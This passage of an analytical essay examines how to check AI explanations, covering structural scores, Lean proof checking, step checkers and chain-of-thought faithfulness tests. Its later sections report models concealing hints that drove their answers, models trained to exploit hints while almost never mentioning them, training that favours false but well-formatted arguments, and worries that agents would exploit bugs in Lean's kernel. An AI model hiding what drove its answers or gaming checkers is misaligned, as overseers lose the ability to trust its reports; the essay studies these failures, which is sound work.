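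Four models are also too few to take a matching ranking seriously. Any one metric has a 1 in 24 chance of matching by luck, so with nine unrelated metrics, the chance of at least one match would be about a third.

Even the lower correlations partly reflect task difficulty, because they pool images classified with different numbers of examples and categories. Giving the models five labelled images per category instead of one raised both accuracy and discriminativeness, while adding categories lowered both. The judge also saw the image and the model's chosen category. It was told to ignore whether the choice was right, but if it recognised a beagle that the model had called a pug, it would probably find little to distinguish the animal as a pug. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the judge's ability to classify the image.

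### Outputs that software can't use

An output that software can't process may fail both the accuracy check and the explanation check for that same reason, which may have inflated SEF's correlations. In the database study, for example, between 16 and 18 queries per prompt didn't run, and each counted as both a wrong answer and a failing trace.

| Prompt | Likelihood ratio, all queries | Likelihood ratio, queries that ran |
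|---|---|---|
| Query only | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| Summary first | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Contract first | 1.52 | 1.16 |

Among the queries that ran, those that passed the check were slightly less likely to be correct for two of the three prompts, although the sample is too small to be confident in this difference. The check's small benefit came largely from detecting queries that crashed, which a company would notice anyway because the database returns an error.

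### Asking image classifiers to explain

A correlation doesn't show whether a better explanation would lead to a better answer. Testing that requires changing the explanation and measuring accuracy. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues did this by asking for the same classifications in five formats, from a label alone to statements in description logic, a formal language for defining categories. The prompts put the explanation before the label, so writing it could affect the model's choice.

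| Format | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| Short prose explanation | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| List of visible features | 96.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% |
| If–then rules | 95.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 92.3% |
| Description logic | 96.2% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 88.9% | 90.1% |

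Average accuracy fell with each more formal format, though a short prose explanation barely lowered it. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone. But Qwen, the smallest dense model in the test, accounts for about 3 points of the 3.7-point drop. The average of the other three models fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, which is within the margin of error.

Qwen's explanations in description logic were also nearly empty. The judge gave them 5.00 for conciseness but 1.09 for specificity and 1.06 for covering what was in the image. The prompt illustrated the format with placeholders such as "F1". Copying these would explain the scores, but the paper doesn't report whether Qwen did so. Some of Qwen's errors may also have been labels the program couldn't read. The program took the label from a marked field, and the paper doesn't report how often that field was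 missing.

### Training models to write clearer reasoning

Instead of changing the prompt, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, changed the training. They taught Qwen3 models of three sizes to divide their reasoning into labelled sections: an interpretation of the problem, the known facts, a plan, the derivation, the answer, and a self-assessment with a confidence rating. Reinforcement learning then rewarded four things equally:

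reward = ¼ × (correct answer + sections in order + references to earlier sections + accurate confidence)

The reward for references checked only whether the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" appeared in the derivation. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on ordinary chains of thought and rewarded only correct answers.

Sun and colleagues report that interpretability improved by 44% while accuracy on four main benchmarks stayed similar. They instructed the model judging readability not to evaluate the mathematics, so a clear but wrong derivation could win. These results are consistent with readability and accuracy being mostly separate.

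The structured models were less accurate on harder problems. They scored lower in all nine comparisons on three sets of competition mathematics, by an average of 5.6 points. The largest model scored 56.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 68.3% for the version trained only for correct answers. The structured models were also less accurate in eight of nine comparisons on common sense, science and programming questions. Sun and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since only a quarter of the reward was for correct answers.

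The gain in readability depends on the judge. The main judge, QwQ-32B, comes from the same family as the models it rated. When Claude Opus compared the outputs of the largest models, it rated the two versions equal in 52% of pairs, the structured version better in 26% and the ordinary one better in 22%. Human raters preferred the structured version in 52.4% of judgments and the ordinary one in 46.7%. With about 240 judgments, that difference could be due to chance, though raters called the structured version "clearly better" more often than the ordinary one (26.4% against 10.1%).

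In a further test, Sun and colleagues took runs with right answers, multiplied every number in the first three sections by a random factor between 2 and 5, and had the models write the rest again. Between 4.4% and 50% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model and benchmark, so the derivation evidently uses the earlier sections to some extent. But because only runs with right answers were used, some would probably have gone wrong the second time even with the original numbers, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. The 50% figure comes from the smallest model on GPQA Diamond, where its normal accuracy is about 25%, no better than guessing among four options.

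### Readable text and useful training text

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* whether the reasoning that people find clearest is also the best for training models. They trained four small models on questions about events that overlap in time. Each model learned from one of four kinds of reasoning: raw chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, summaries of those chains, explanations written afterwards, or short, verifiably correct derivations generated by an algorithm.

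Raw R1 chains produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models, and the algorithm's correct derivations produced some of the lowest. But people rated the correct derivations as more interpretable. Four groups of 25 people each rated one kind of text on a scale from 1 to 5. The R1 chains averaged 3.4 across the interpretability questions, while the correct derivations scored between 4.6 and 4.9. Readers also found the R1 chains about twice as mentally demanding.

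The four kinds of text differed in length and content as well as clarity, so the study doesn't show that unclear reasoning makes models more accurate. A long R1 chain may contain more for a model to learn from. The accuracy figures also come from a single set of questions, and each group rated only five examples. The study undermines the assumption that making reasoning more readable will also improve a model, but it doesn't address whether the clearer of two explanations from the same model is more likely to be right.

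### A distraction that changes the answer

Another way to separate explanation quality from accuracy is to make the problem harder and see which scores change. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without a passage that looked useful but didn't affect the solution. Each version came with and without a request for a complete explanation, and every model answered each combination five times.

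Asking for an explanation raised accuracy on the original problems from 55.2% to 62.2%, even though models often explained their answers without being asked. Adding the irrelevant passage then lowered accuracy by more than this gain. The table shows the results when the prompt asked for an explanation.

| Share of responses | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
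| Reasoning matches the reference solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer follows from the stated reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Accuracy fell by 13 points, but nearly as many responses as before contained an explanation whose conclusion followed from its steps. On average, answers also remained about as stable over the five attempts, and models without a reasoning mode repeated their answers slightly more often than before.

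The figures also limit how useful coherence could be as a filter. A response is coherent if its answer follows from its stated reasoning. With the irrelevant passage, 50.9% of answers were wrong but only 15.4% of responses were incoherent. Even if every incoherent response had a wrong answer, about 70% of the wrong answers would still have come from coherent responses. The likelihood ratio of a coherent response could therefore be at most 1 / 0.70 ≈ 1.4. Keeping only coherent responses would raise accuracy from 49% to 58% at best.

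Only the comparison with a reference solution fell along with accuracy. The judge, Grok 4.3, had both the right answer and a worked solution for every problem, which a company diagnosing a new outage wouldn't have. It may also have marked reasoning down because the final answer was wrong. A second judge agreed with 97.6% of a sample of its marks, but both could have the same bias. To test for it, Akimitsu would need judges who mark individual steps without seeing the final answer.

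## What it takes to certify that reasoning is correct

To certify reasoning, a check has to guarantee that whatever passes is correct. A score that depends only on how an explanation is written, without a worked solution like the one Akimitsu's judge had, can't give this guarantee.

### The substitution argument

1. A score depends on certain features of an explanation, such as its headings, linking phrases or sentence labels. Explanations with the same features get the same score.
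2. In any correct piece of reasoning, someone can replace a true premise with a false one without changing those features.
3. The altered explanation then gets the same score as the original, although its reasoning is incorrect.
4. So any threshold low enough to pass a correct explanation also passes an incorrect one.

This reasoning depends mostly on the second line. That line holds for SEF's phrase counts, and it held for the five-sentence argument under TRACE, where replacing "payment" with "delivery" made the conclusion false and left the score at 0.69. If only some correct explanations had a false counterpart with the same score, a threshold could certify the others, but it would have to reject every explanation that has one.

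The mechanism in the outage record could be true without any substitution in the text. Suppose that on another afternoon release 41 really did exhaust the servers' memory, and the model returned the same record word for word. The mechanism would be true for that afternoon and false for the original one, but any score computed from the text alone would be the same for both.

This includes a model judge. Its training may cover enough chemistry for it to detect a false claim about acids, because that claim is false everywhere, but not the date this shop's certificate expired. Giving the judge the logs helps only if they record something that differed between the two afternoons, such as memory readings. Restarts and timeouts would look the same on both. A check can therefore certify more or less of an explanation depending on what it compares the explanation with.

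### Evidence short of a certificate

One reply is that a score can be useful without certifying anything. That is true, and the argument doesn't deny it.

But useful evidence can be far too weak for a decision. Suppose 60% of a model's diagnoses are right, which is odds of 1.5, and a company wants to act only on diagnoses that are 99% likely to be right, which is odds of 99. The company then needs a check with a likelihood ratio of 66. In Akimitsu's data, the ratio for a coherent response was at most 1.4. Thirteen independent checks with a ratio of 1.4 would be enough combined, since 1.4¹³ is about 79. But checks on the form of the same text are rarely independent, because a model that writes tidy records will pass most of them whether or not its diagnosis is right.

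The ratio is also specific to one model and prompt. If the company starts asking for the features that the score rewards, as SEF's prompt does, a pass will be weaker evidence than it was when the ratio was measured.

### Where checking form is enough

A more damaging reply to the argument is that in a formal language, every rule of inference preserves truth, so a program that checks only whether each step has a permitted form does certify the conclusion. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is such a language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as the most popular one among mathematicians. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

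Here is a very small Lean proof about the outage:

```
theorem diagnosis (Expired TimedOut : Prop)
    (h1 : Expired) (h2 : Expired → TimedOut) : TimedOut := h2 h1
```

The names in the first line stand for two statements, "the certificate expired" and "requests timed out". h1 is a proof that the certificate expired, and h2 is a proof that an expired certificate leads to timeouts. Lean treats h2 as a function that turns a proof of the first statement into a proof of the second, so "h2 h1" is a proof that requests timed out.

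A small program called the kernel checks each proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the kernel works out which statement a proof proves and compares it with the stated theorem. If the proof ended with "h1" instead of "h2 h1", it would prove the wrong statement and the kernel would reject it. A person, a search program or a language model can produce the proof by any method, because the kernel checks the finished proof from the beginning.

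The substitution argument fails at its second line for Lean proofs, because a premise in a Lean proof must be an axiom, an earlier theorem or an assumption written into the theorem itself. If someone replaces a proved premise with a false one, the kernel rejects the proof unless the false premise is declared as an axiom or an assumption. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, and a gap that the writer skipped with the placeholder "sorry" appears in the list as an additional one.

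But the kernel would still accept the proof if "Expired" in the example were renamed "MemoryRanOut". The theorem is only that if the memory ran out, and if that leads to timeouts, then requests timed out. That conditional would be true of any two events. Lean can certify a theorem about prime numbers outright because mathematics starts from agreed axioms. There are no agreed axioms about what happened in the shop at 14:20, so a formal diagnosis would be only as good as the engineers' assumptions.

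### A certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

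- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check on university servers. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations they rely on.

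Using several checkers matters because a kernel is software and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner then built a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. This checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

The proof was close to useless as an explanation. At one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to read it. Landymore (2026) notes in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published no paper explaining it in ordinary language and estimated that a written version would run to 60,000 pages. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers with help from three AI systems. Its second draft has 265 pages and still rests on thirteen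 hypotheses it doesn't prove outright. A 76,000-line version of the Lean proof followed within days, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs fail this test. A reader can accept their point about what mathematicians want from proofs without doubting the result, since understanding and correctness are separate properties. The outage record is the reverse case, because it is wrong even though any engineer could understand it in a minute.

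### Whether the statement says what someone meant

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement expresses what people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A straightforward way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

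That mistake is harmless in one respect, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the statement mistakenly required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would hold trivially because no such n exists, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these, or 13%, doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

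Checking a statement can itself take a lot of work. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine the theorem's meaning, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already produced a formal version for Mathlib, and specialists had examined it. That version also predated the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work.

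### Running the steps without the question

Most explanations are in ordinary language, which a proof-checking kernel can't check. One substitute is to carry out the explanation as a set of instructions and check the result. In *TRUE* (Yang, 2026), a model writes its reasoning as a series of steps, leaving out intermediate results and the final answer. A second program receives the steps but not the original question. A language model interprets each step, and conventional software does the arithmetic and matching. The explanation passes if the result equals the one in the answer key.

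Yang's main measure is

execution consistency = right answers that the steps reproduce / all right answers

GPT-4o mini, an older model, answered 200 questions from each of six benchmarks. The table shows averages over four prompting methods.

| Benchmark | Right answers | Execution consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 93.2% | 98.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 75.6% | 95.4% |
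| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 44.9% | 94.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 70.0% | 85.8% |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several sources) | 24.0% | 38.5% |

The prompting method made a large difference to how often right answers failed blind execution. On the reasoning puzzles, ordinary chain of thought and a method that has the model plan first had nearly the same accuracy (71.5% and 70.0%), but 4.2% of the right answers failed with chain of thought, compared with 54.3% when the model planned first.

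Yang calls these cases hidden failures and interprets them as unfaithful reasoning, but many could have a simpler explanation, which is that the program lacks information it needs. A step such as "find the director's birthplace" is good reasoning, but a program without access to that fact can't carry it out. Yang gives this reason for the low figure on HotpotQA. Plans probably also leave out details that a solution needs. Failing blind execution shows that an explanation isn't self-contained, but doesn't show that it is wrong or unfaithful.

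A pass has a different weakness, because the reference contains only the correct answer and can't be used to check the reasoning. Someone can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. This procedure is invalid but gives the right answer, much like the database queries that returned correct answers from invalid traces. Without a reference answer, blind execution can show only whether the steps lead to the model's own answer. For example, "Find the last change before the outage and name it as the cause" is easy to execute and leads to release 41, the model's answer.

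### Checking single steps

Changing the numbers can expose a lucky procedure. Crossing out the sixes in 36/64 gives 3/4, but the right answer is 9/16. Yang uses this idea to weight individual steps. A program creates variants of a problem, and each step gets

weight = C × R

C is 1 if a model judge classifies the step as agreeing with a reference step and 0 if not. R is the share of variants on which the step runs successfully. A step that agrees with the reference and runs successfully on four of five variants has a weight of 0.8. Calculating this weight requires a reference solution as well as an answer key.

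Without a reference solution, a step checker has to rely on its own knowledge. It usually looks for the first wrong step, because later steps may follow correctly from it. In the outage record, the first wrong step is the claim that release 41 exhausted the memory.

Even a good step checker can't certify that a chain of reasoning is correct. Suppose it accepts 98% of correct steps, misses 10% of wrong ones, and makes its mistakes independently. The probability of passing is then 0.98³⁰ = 55% for a correct chain of 30 steps and 0.10 × 0.98²⁹ = 5.6% for a chain with one wrong step. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 9.8, which would raise a 60% chance of being correct to 94%. That is far better than any structural score in the previous section, but about one in sixteen accepted chains would still be wrong.

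A checker needs far greater precision for longer arguments. One that wrongly rejected one declaration in a million would have a 77% chance of rejecting the correct Riemann proof, which has 1.5 million declarations. Lean's kernel avoids this by applying fixed rules instead of making judgments.

Real step checkers also make correlated mistakes, particularly when the checker and the writer are the same model. Tests with artificially inserted errors can make checkers look better than they are. ROSCOE's best metrics detected such errors almost perfectly, but their results matched experts' judgments of errors in real outputs only moderately. A checker's skill can also be limited to one subject. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, small models' ability to recognise bad mathematical reasoning didn't extend to graduate-level science.

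No check of this kind can detect omissions. If the outage record had included only the server restart and the request timeouts, every statement in it would have been true, and the checker would have found no wrong step.

### Exact answers from a model checker

Some systems are simple enough for a program to calculate which claims about them are true. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) applies this to policies, rules for choosing one action after another. One example is a policy for crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, when any step may slip sideways. People increasingly ask language models to explain why a policy chose an action, and these explanations contain claims such as "moving right is the best option here".

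The method needs a complete description of the environment, with every state, every action and the probability of each outcome. A model checker, a program that examines all possible states, then computes the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal. For an action a in state s, this is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(next state | s, a) × V(next state)

V is the best achievable probability of success from a state, so it equals the highest Q among the actions there. Suppose moving right reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a hole, while moving down always leads to a tile from which the best achievable probability of success is 0.9. Then Q is 0.8 for moving right and 0.9 for moving down, so an explanation in which moving right is the best move is incorrect.

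Gross and Spieker tested three models in seven environments, choosing cases that the calculation suggested would be hard. The models had to name the best or worst action, rank all the actions, compare the safety of two states, and identify dead ends and states that every successful route must pass through.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random answers | 0.51 |
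| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 |

Scores vary widely between environments, which the averages don't show. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river-crossing puzzle with the wolf, goat and cabbage, which it had probably seen many times in training. On a scheduling task, it scored 0.59 and named the best action in 25% of cases, compared with 30% for random answers.

The reference answers are exact, but the test is narrow. The models answered set questions in a fixed format, so the test measures knowledge that a good explanation would require, not the quality of explanations they write freely. The questions were also about the best possible behaviour, whereas a real policy may choose an action for bad reasons. Gross and Spieker suggest using the results to judge how far to trust the same models where nobody has a formal description. The gap in scores between the puzzle and the scheduling task makes that doubtful,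 since a model's score in one environment is a poor predictor of its score in another.

An engineer could describe the shop's servers in the same way and compute how likely each fault is to cause timeouts. But if the description left out certificates, the model checker would compute exact probabilities for a system that differs from the shop's.

### Comparison with experts' criteria

Problems in medicine or astronomy often have neither a formal description nor a reference solution, but experts can say what a good explanation should consider. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) turned such advice into a score for seven tasks. For each task, an AI research tool drafted a list of criteria from the literature, and specialists corrected it. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that patients over 65 are at greater risk.

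To score an explanation, GPT-5 mini splits it into single claims and discards those that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the answer. It groups the others by criterion and labels each group as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). A claim gets the highest value among its groups, and a discarded claim gets 0. The score is the average:

T-FIX score = sum of claim values / number of claims

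Suppose the criteria for outages included recent releases, server restarts and failed requests. The outage record makes four main claims: release 41 went live at 14:00, it exhausted the memory, the servers restarted, and requests timed out. The filter should discard the memory claim because nothing in the logs supports it. If the other three count as complete, the record scores 0.75. Comparing claims with the input catches the false premise, but the score is still high because the record discusses the kind of evidence experts consider.

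GPT-5.2 Pro, when simply asked to explain its answers, scored about 0.90 for estimating properties of the universe from maps of matter and 0.43 for predicting sepsis. Across six models and four prompting methods, most correlations between the score and accuracy were weak or not statistically significant. The score covers only what a model writes, which may not match what it used to reach its answer. For example, a model could use a patient's age without mentioning it. The data therefore don't establish Havaldar and colleagues' conclusion that today's best models don't appear to rely on expert reasoning.

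A claim can also be labelled as aligned when its conclusion is wrong. Havaldar and colleagues count "The patient is NOT at risk as they are 37" as fully aligned with the criterion on age, yet people of 37 do get sepsis. An individual score also ignores how many criteria the explanation covers, so an explanation with one claim that fits one criterion scores a perfect 1. The score is best suited to finding explanations that dwell on irrelevant details, which can't be detected from an accuracy figure.

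### When a score becomes a training target

The substitution argument has a further consequence once a company trains a model to score well. A common training method rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability of a text = old probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a true explanation and its false counterpart get the same reward, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. A model that wrote the false version three times as often as the true one before training will still do so afterwards. The reward gives it no reason to prefer the truth.

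Training favours a false version of an argument over the correct one if the false version scores higher. The correct five-sentence argument about the certificate scored 0.69 under TRACE, while a false version without doubts or checks scored 0.95. With β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the false version against the correct one by e^(0.26 / 0.1), or about 13. This fits what Kim and Yang saw when they used TRACE as the only reward, and their need to reward right answers as well.

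Rewarding correct answers may not be enough if they carry little weight in the total reward. In Sun and colleagues' 2025 ReFIne experiment, a correct answer made up only a quarter of the reward, and the rest depended on format and accurate confidence. A wrong answer with the right format and suitably low confidence could receive 0.75 out of 1, while a correct answer with accurate confidence but no sections or references received 0.50.

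This may be one reason the structured models did worse on competition mathematics than the versions rewarded only for correct answers. But the two groups also learned from differently formatted examples, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

AI agents could also try to exploit proof checkers. The Lean Language Reference advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and in 2026 some people worried that agents would look for bugs in Lean's kernel instead of proving theorems. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to. If one succeeded, the false proof would expose a bug that programmers could fix, whereas a false explanation can get a perfect structural score even when the scoring program works exactly as specified.

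## Whether the explanation reports what drove the answer

Lean's kernel checks a proof without checking how a model found it, so a model could reach a certified proof by luck. Checking that reasoning is correct therefore doesn't show whether it accurately describes what drove the model's answer.

### Correct but unfaithful, faithful but wrong

Suppose two models diagnose the outage from logs to which an engineer has added the note "I suspect the certificate." Model A gives the true chain of events, from the expired certificate to the restarts. Model B writes, "Release 41 was the last change before the outage, so it was the cause." The engineers then change the input and run both models again.

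| Change to the input | Model A's diagnosis | Model B's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | Certificate | Release 41 |
| The note names the database | Database | Release 41 |
| The deployment log includes a later release, 42 | Certificate | Release 42 |

Model A's diagnosis follows the note, but its explanation leaves out the note, so the explanation is unfaithful even though every step in it is true. Model B's explanation is faithful because the model does choose the last change, although choosing the last change is a bad way to diagnose an outage.

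Most tests of faithfulness work like the engineers' experiment. Researchers change something, see what happens to the answer, and compare the result with the explanation. SEF's "faithfulness" metrics, by contrast, use only the text.

### The hint test

The best-known test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
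3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In its simplest form, the score is

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For a group of more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

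Anthropic also trained a model on difficult mathematics and coding problems to see whether relying more on its reasoning would make that reasoning more faithful. Its faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Another experiment rewarded models for wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to use the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

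The test assumes that the hint caused the switch, but answers vary between runs, so a model may sometimes have switched anyway. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking for an explanation can itself change the decision. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought. On harder problems, a model might have to mention what it relies on.

### The same test in 2026

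Both of those models are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. Models mentioned it least often (35.5%) when it made an option look like their own earlier answer.

DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for it. Part of the difference may come from how each study decided what counts as mentioning a hint. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 switched answers:

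| Method | Faithful |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% |
| Keyword search, then a panel of model judges | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, which required the hint to play a real part in the reasoning | 69.7% |

The last two methods differed by 30.6 percentage points for one model, Qwen3.5 27B. A company therefore can't compare rates from different studies unless they used the same judge and instructions.

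Young also found by keyword search that about 87.5% of chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. But the gap may not be specific to hints, because a final answer is usually a short summary that omits most of the reasoning. Under either explanation, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not see the hint acknowledged.

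### Unfaithful or incomplete

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model performs a vast number of operations at once, and any description in ordinary language has to leave most of them out. A chain of thought could omit the hint and still describe other parts of the process correctly.

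The hint test, run on three small models, classified at least 80% of the switched cases as unfaithful. The filler-token test replaces the chain of thought with three dots, and a chain passes if the answer changes, because this shows that the text mattered. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains classified as unfaithful passed this second test, and in one setting 60% did.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of several explanations would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the hint about a professor, this chance was close to 0.9 with 16 explanations. For the other two models, it stayed below 0.5. Extra explanations made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual marks.

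A chance of 0.9 over 16 explanations is compatible with a low rate for each one. If every explanation independently mentions the hint with probability p, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.9

gives p ≈ 0.13. The model can evidently report the hint, but a person who reads a single explanation would miss it 87% of the time.

Passing the filler-token test doesn't make an explanation complete either. Model A might write down the suspect named in the note and then build its diagnosis on that sentence. Its answer would then depend on a chain of thought that doesn't mention the note. Zaman and Srivastava similarly found evidence that hints partly influenced answers through chains of thought that never mentioned them.

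A model could also pass the hint test by mentioning everything. An outage record that listed every line of the logs as a reason would never omit a hint, but would be useless. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2026) examines the tradeoff between concise and comprehensive explanations in 75 models, and how far models can game such metrics.

### The reversed-question test

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints. They asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations, for 4,834 pairs of questions about places, books, films and similar subjects. The right answer to one question in each pair is yes, and to the other no. Each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

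- the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other;
- its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 percentage points;
- the question it got wrong more often was the one whose right answer went against this leaning.

The last two conditions help to separate a bias towards one answer from ignorance. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the published example it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river, but the model answered no to that question in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places so far apart, and each argument looks reasonable to someone who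 sees only one of them.

| Model | Pairs classified as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has almost no unfaithful pairs in this test, although it omitted most hints in Anthropic's test. The results are compatible because Anthropic counted only cases in which the hint had changed the answer, whereas this test counts all pairs, including those where no bias affected the answer. A model without a strong leaning towards yes or no passes this test even if its explanations omit other influences on its answers.

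Arcuschin and colleagues consider another explanation, that rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls. The stated reasons would then be accurate, and only the facts would differ. They found evidence against this. Models often kept the same facts for one version of a question and altered them for the other, and the models' internal states partly encoded the bias before any reasoning began. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

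### Causal concept faithfulness

The hint test covers one influence planted by the researcher, and the reversed-question test covers one kind of bias. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead tests everything a question mentions. A helper model lists the concepts in the question, such as a patient's symptoms or vital signs, and writes new versions that each remove or change one concept. The tested model answers each version 50 times.

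The effect of a concept is the average, over the new versions, of

Σ new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

where the sum covers all possible answers. Suppose a model blames release 41 in 80% of runs and the certificate in 20%, and removing the deployment log reverses these figures. The log's effect is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.83. If removing the restarts changes nothing, their effect is 0.

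The second measurement is how often the explanations imply that a concept influenced the answer. The score for a question is the correlation between the two:

causal concept faithfulness = correlation(effects of concepts, mention rates of concepts)

The score is high if explanations often mention the concepts with large effects and rarely mention the others. Because 50 answers give only a rough estimate, Matton and colleagues combined information from different questions in a statistical model.

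One medical exam question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure, is alert on arrival at the hospital, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The model has to choose the best long-term treatment. These are three of the concepts and the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that mention it |
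|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The concept with the largest effect never appeared in the explanations. A doctor might find the other two concepts good reasons for the answer, so reading the explanation wouldn't reveal the problem. Across all concepts in the question, the score was −0.27 (90% interval −0.75 to 0.22). Over 30 exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, but the intervals overlap too much to rank these models, all of which are now dated.

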